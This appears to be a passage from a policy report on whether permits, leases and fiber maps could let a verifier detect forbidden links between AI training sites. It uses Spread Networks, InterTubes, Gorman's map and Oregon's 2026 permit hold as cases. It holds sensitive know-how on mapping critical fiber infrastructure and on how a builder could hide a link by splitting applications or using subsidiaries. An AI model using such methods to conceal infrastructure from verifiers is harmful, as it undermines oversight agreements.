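The biggest obstacle was probably knowing which name to search for. Spread Networks worked through a subsidiary and a contractor, so someone who searched highway files for "Spread Networks" might have found nothing. Once Telecom Ramblings had the right name, it quickly found a securities filing that suggested about $75 million of debt. The filing would have been useful earlier, but nobody outside the project had a reason to look for it.

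Each office also held the papers for only its own stretch. Zayo's permits illustrate this problem, even though the company does not hide its network. The U.S. Forest Service's *Zayo Fiber Optics Project* page covers 104,145 feet of conduit, or nearly 20 miles, along Highway 26 between Prineville and Mitchell in Oregon. The agency began asking for comments on that project on July 2, 2019. Twenty days later, it began asking for comments on about 14 miles of Zayo conduit around Mount Hood, which it lists on a separate page.

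Neither summary mentions the other project or gives the cable's endpoints. The Highway 26 stretch is probably part of the route from Prineville to Umatilla. If so, there was an official record of part of Zayo's long cable about seven months before the Bureau of Land Management wrote to tribes about the southern section. The Mount Hood stretch may belong to a different route, but a reader could not tell from these two pages alone.

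City permits can be even more fragmented. On February 6, 2026, the City of Tucson (2026) received three consecutively numbered applications to lay conduit for Zayo. Two people filed them, and each application has its own street address. The lengths are 5,261, 5,258 and 5,024 feet, all just under a mile (5,280 feet), so somebody probably split a longer route into pieces. The city sent the longest one back for changes, while another had already reached the inspection stage. The descriptions include Zayo's name and the contractor's, but not the cable's purpose or final destination.

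A searcher can notice a route without finding every record. Suppose a cable crosses 20 counties and the searcher has an even chance of finding the record in each one. The searcher would find about ten records, probably enough to see a line across the map. But a verifier most needs the records for the two end counties, and the chance of finding both would be only one in four.

Spread also needed fewer amplifier huts than usual, which meant fewer land deals and building permits for someone to find. It placed the huts about 120 km apart, so the whole route would have needed about ten, compared with 13 on Zayo's shorter route from Umatilla to Reno.

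Radio towers are easier to trace than cables. On a mountain near Route 45, Lewis visited one of 38 microwave towers that traders later used to send prices faster than Spread's cable could. A metal plate on the fence had an FCC license number. Lewis wrote that a day's online search starting from that number would lead to the story behind the tower, including a July 2012 application. No national office keeps a comparable license for every cable in the ground. A hiker could have followed Spread's cable to the exchanges at either end, but only after crews had put up white and orange marker poles every few hundred yards.

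Anyone who could time signals on Spread's cable could have told that it was not one of the existing routes. A round trip took 13.33 milliseconds. Light travels about 204 km through fiber in a millisecond, so the cable could not be longer than about 1,360 km, or 845 miles. Round trips on the existing routes took over three milliseconds longer, equivalent to about 190 extra miles of cable in each direction. Timing would be much less useful for finding a link between AI sites, because a training run can tolerate longer delays and the builder could choose an ordinary, slower route.

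### How InterTubes mapped the long-haul network

Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, published a method for mapping long-distance US fiber from public material. They included a connection if it was at least 30 miles long, joined places with at least 100,000 people, or had at least two companies sharing it. They built the map in four steps:

1. They collected detailed maps from nine companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Zayo. These contained 267 nodes, mostly cities, and 512 conduits.
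2. They checked the locations against public records and looked for signs that companies shared a conduit.
3. They added 11 companies whose maps gave the cities they connected but not the exact paths. They provisionally placed each connection along the nearest known road, railway or other right-of-way.
4. They went back to the public records to confirm or correct those paths.

The finished map had 273 nodes, 542 conduits and 2,411 links. It had many more links than conduits because InterTubes counted each company's connections separately, even where several companies shared a conduit.

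InterTubes used many of the records that a verifier would want, such as right-of-way filings and environmental impact statements. It also used fiber leases, franchise agreements with local governments, plans for road projects, press releases and a city council update with photographs of fiber. Another source was the website about the settlements between telephone companies and landowners along railways.

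Sprint's map, for example, showed a connection between Los Angeles and San Francisco but not the path it took. InterTubes looked for the path with a web search for both cities, the names of two carriers and "IRU" (indefeasible right of use, a long-term right to use fibers in another company's cable). The search turned up an agency filing that put Sprint on the same route as AT&T, CenturyLink, Level 3 and Verizon. The filing also showed shared conduits elsewhere in the country, including between Dallas and Houston.

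In Florida, Cox's map showed a link from Gainesville to Ocala, again without its path. A lease showed that Cox used Level 3's fiber there, and Level 3 had published a detailed map of its own network. The researchers could therefore trace Cox's link without finding a construction permit for it.

The researchers could often identify a cable's route by elimination because only a few roads, railways or other corridors join any two cities. If the records ruled out the alternatives, the remaining corridor was probably the right one. Some cables did not follow a road or railway. The researchers checked one of these, near Laurel, Mississippi, against satellite images. Another, from Anaheim, California, to Las Vegas, followed a fuel pipeline, so a verifier should also look for records from pipeline companies.

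### What the map leaves out

Durairajan and colleagues state that their map is incomplete. They read hundreds of documents but covered only 20 companies. Spread Networks is not among them, although its cable had been in service for about five years by then. The trench might still be on the map if one of the 20 companies leased space in it, but a reader who treated the map as a complete list of networks would have missed one that the trade press had covered widely.

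InterTubes also relied mostly on the companies' own maps. The nine detailed maps in the first step supplied 94% of the conduits, and the other 30 came from companies that had at least published the cities they served. InterTubes is therefore good evidence that public records can help locate a known connection, but it did not test whether they can reveal a network whose owner publishes nothing. A state with a forbidden link would not provide the map that the method starts from.

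The researchers treated a link as better supported if it ran along a known right-of-way. This check works for the companies with detailed maps. It is weaker for the other companies because the researchers had placed those links along a right-of-way themselves, so a match could result from that placement. The filings and leases from the fourth step are much better evidence.

Where several companies share a conduit, construction records may also miss all but the first. At least two of the 20 companies shared 486 of the 542 conduits, or about 90%, and more than 17 companies shared 12 of them. The researchers compared the map with almost five million traceroutes, tests that list the machines an internet message passes through. The map already showed 18 companies in the conduit between Portland and Seattle, and the traceroutes suggested another 13. A private link between computing sites would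 not normally carry public internet traffic, so traceroutes would miss it.

*Characteristics of Metro Fiber Deployments in the US* (2020), by Mani, Hall and colleagues, extended the work to cities with 204 maps showing about 505,000 miles of fiber, nearly all of it along roads. City maps matter for finding the last few miles of a link. But most of these maps came from the companies' own websites, and Mani and colleagues warned that there is no objective record of all US fiber to compare them with. Nobody appears to have published a test of either project's maps against the owners' as-built drawings, so the share of cables they miss is unknown.

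### Sean Gorman's map and the calls for secrecy

Twelve years before InterTubes, Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, made a map that alarmed officials. The Washington Post article *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (Blumenfeld, 2003) reported that the map showed US businesses in every sector and the fiber network connecting them. Gorman could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which companies had lines into the building. None of his material was classified. He found it on the internet, though George Mason University (2003) added that he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, also bought some data from private firms.

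The lines into particular buildings would have been the most useful part for a verifier, because construction permits often omit a cable's endpoints. They also worried people most. At a meeting of finance executives, Gorman and Schintler clicked on one cable into a Manhattan office and brought up the names of 25 telecom providers. The executives suggested that the two not leave the building with the laptop.

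Richard Clarke, who had recently left his job as White House cyberterrorism chief, said Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. John Derrick, chairman of the power company Pepco, asked why the country had left so much information in public. Brenton Greene of the Department of Homeland Security praised the research but compared it to a cookbook for attacking the nation's infrastructure. He recommended against distributing it openly.

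George Mason University insisted that the Post leave out the results and decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts of his work. Only three people could enter the lab. When their computer broke down, they froze the hard drive, smashed it and rubbed magnets over the pieces. According to Rappaport, in *On the Map*, Gorman eventually published the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. In 2006 he and two professors founded a mapping company whose main clients included the Department of Homeland Security.

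The case for secrecy was that records that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, was skeptical, and told the radio program On the Media (WNYC Studios) that Gorman had only compiled public information and that a terrorist would not need a dissertation to find a weak point. Michael Vatis, who founded the federal government's National Infrastructure Protection Center, also doubted that obscurity would provide security, but he worried about the time between exposing a weakness and fixing it.

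Aftergood has a good argument about terrorists, who may need only one target. But Gorman seems to have created new knowledge by combining the records. Each company presumably knew a good deal about its own connections, yet the finance executives were amazed to see how much their systems depended on one another. A verifier who combined permits, leases and site data would also create new knowledge, so a state could object to the combined map on honest security grounds even if it had no forbidden link to hide. China's secrecy law already allows for this by protecting ordinary data that become secret when combined.

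The US government had little power to order Gorman to stop. Aftergood pointed out that, except for private work on nuclear weapons, the government can classify only its own information. It could still encourage researchers to keep quiet. Greene was trying to help Gorman's center get federal funding. Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, said officials use research grants to discourage speech they could not constitutionally ban. A verifier that relied on academic mappers might lose their help even if the law did not change.

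Attitudes later relaxed, at least toward less detailed maps. In 2003 a spokesman for the Department of Homeland Security said the department was pleased that Gorman and the university would not publish the full report. By 2015 the department was distributing the InterTubes map to researchers through its own data portal. That map showed routes between cities rather than lines into individual banks, which may be why the department was comfortable with it. A verifier might face fewer objections if it published only general routes and kept the connections to particular buildings in a secure room, as Gorman did.

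### Oregon's hold on highway permits

On September 8, 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered state agencies to pause unapproved requests to use state property for data center projects. *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, her office's announcement, lists easements and rights-of-way among these requests. Kotek wanted time to study how data centers would affect the state's water, energy and infrastructure. The pause lasts until July 1, 2027, unless the governor's office or the legislature directs otherwise.

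Because of the order, the Oregon Department of Transportation had to work out which of its pending fiber applications were for data centers. A verifier would have a similar task, though the order has nothing to do with limiting AI training. The department put at least 20 applications on hold, according to *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026), an Oregon Capital Chronicle article that Oregon Public Broadcasting republished.

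| Company | Applications on hold | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Zayo | 9 | Morrow to Multnomah counties, and between Wheeler and Clackamas counties |
| Lumen | 9 | Wasco to Umatilla, Baker, Lincoln, Linn and Malheur counties |
| Intermountain Infrastructure Group | 2 | Umatilla County |

Kevin Glenn, the department's spokesperson, said the large amount of conduit the companies had applied to bury, typically along the highway shoulder, "strongly indicated a potential connection to data centers". But he said officials had limited insight into what the projects were for. They had therefore asked the companies to describe them, but had set no deadline.

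Glenn's inference is reasonable, because all three companies own large networks that connect data centers, as does Zayo's earlier cable through Prineville, which has several conduits. But these networks also serve mobile phone companies and other customers. The department wants to know whether the new projects are "specific to data centers", and there may be no clear answer for a shared cable. Even if a project is specific to data centers, that would not show whether the cable would let two sites train one model or only connect them to their users.

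Companies may also install a large amount of conduit for ordinary reasons, such as leaving room for later cables. Oregon has encouraged broadband companies to build during roadworks. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Permanent Administrative Order DOD 4-2025* (2025) lets them place infrastructure in some state highway projects, under rules in effect since January 2026.

One of Zayo's nine applications might show only a few miles of conduit beside a highway. Together, they could show that Zayo was planning a route between two places with data centers, because Morrow County includes Boardman, which has a cluster of them, and Multnomah County includes Portland. The department controls highways throughout the state, so it could easily group the applications by company and see the route. A builder that applied through several subsidiaries, as Spread did through at least one, would be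 harder to spot.

The companies did not respond to the Capital Chronicle's questions over two weeks in October, and it is not publicly known whether they have replied to the department. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called the pauses a burden on companies that had followed the rules. Khara Boender, its West Coast director of government affairs, said the pauses put investment and jobs at risk. *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026) also described the order as a threat to broadband construction.

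These complaints are partly self-interested, but if some of the cables are mainly for homes, hospitals or phone companies, Oregon is delaying them because it has mistaken their purpose. A verifier that caused many such delays would soon lose the cooperation of the companies whose records it needed.

The hold does give the department an advantage that the Pennsylvania officials apparently did not use, because a company that wants its permit has to explain the project before it digs. But the explanation comes from the applicant. Northeastern ITS could have told Oregon, with some truth, that it was building a backbone for rural communities.

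In October, Kotek also told environmental regulators to stop approving new air and water pollution permits for data center projects until the following July, according to News From The States' *Oregon governor orders pause on environmental permits* (2026). The order did not settle the fiber applications. Neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced a decision on them by early December, so we can't calculate how often the department's conduit test was right.

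### Narrowing the list by combining records

An example with invented numbers shows why a verifier should not rely on one sign. Suppose companies build 1,000 long cables in a year and two are forbidden links. Both have a large amount of conduit, but so do 30% of the others. A search for large amounts of conduit would find about 301 cables, and fewer than 1% of them would be forbidden.

Suppose the verifier also checks whether a cable connects two computing sites that are each just under the cap. Both forbidden cables do, along with 1% of the ordinary ones. If the two signs are unrelated, only about three ordinary cables will have both. The verifier would then have about five cables to investigate, two of them forbidden.

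In practice the signs are related, because a company is more likely to lay a lot of conduit if it expects data centers as customers. If 10% of the ordinary cables with a lot of conduit also end at two such sites, about 30 of them remain, and the verifier has 32 suspects. It could still inspect them all, but most of the builders would be innocent.

Requiring more signs also makes it easier to miss a forbidden cable. If each sign independently appears in 80% of forbidden cables, a verifier that requires both will find only 64% of them. Oregon's sign, the spare conduits, may be even less reliable against a careful builder. A builder who had read about the Oregon hold could leave them out, because one ordinary cable in a single conduit has enough fibers for even Epoch AI's extreme training example.

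The cable must end at the two sites, so a verifier that knows where the large sites are should start there and work outward. As InterTubes did, it could list the few roads, railways and pipelines that join each pair of sites, and then ask the owner of each corridor about every cable in it. This would take far fewer searches than reading permits from the whole country, and it would work even if the builder had applied under an unfamiliar name. It would fail if one of the sites was secret or if the cable took a long detour.
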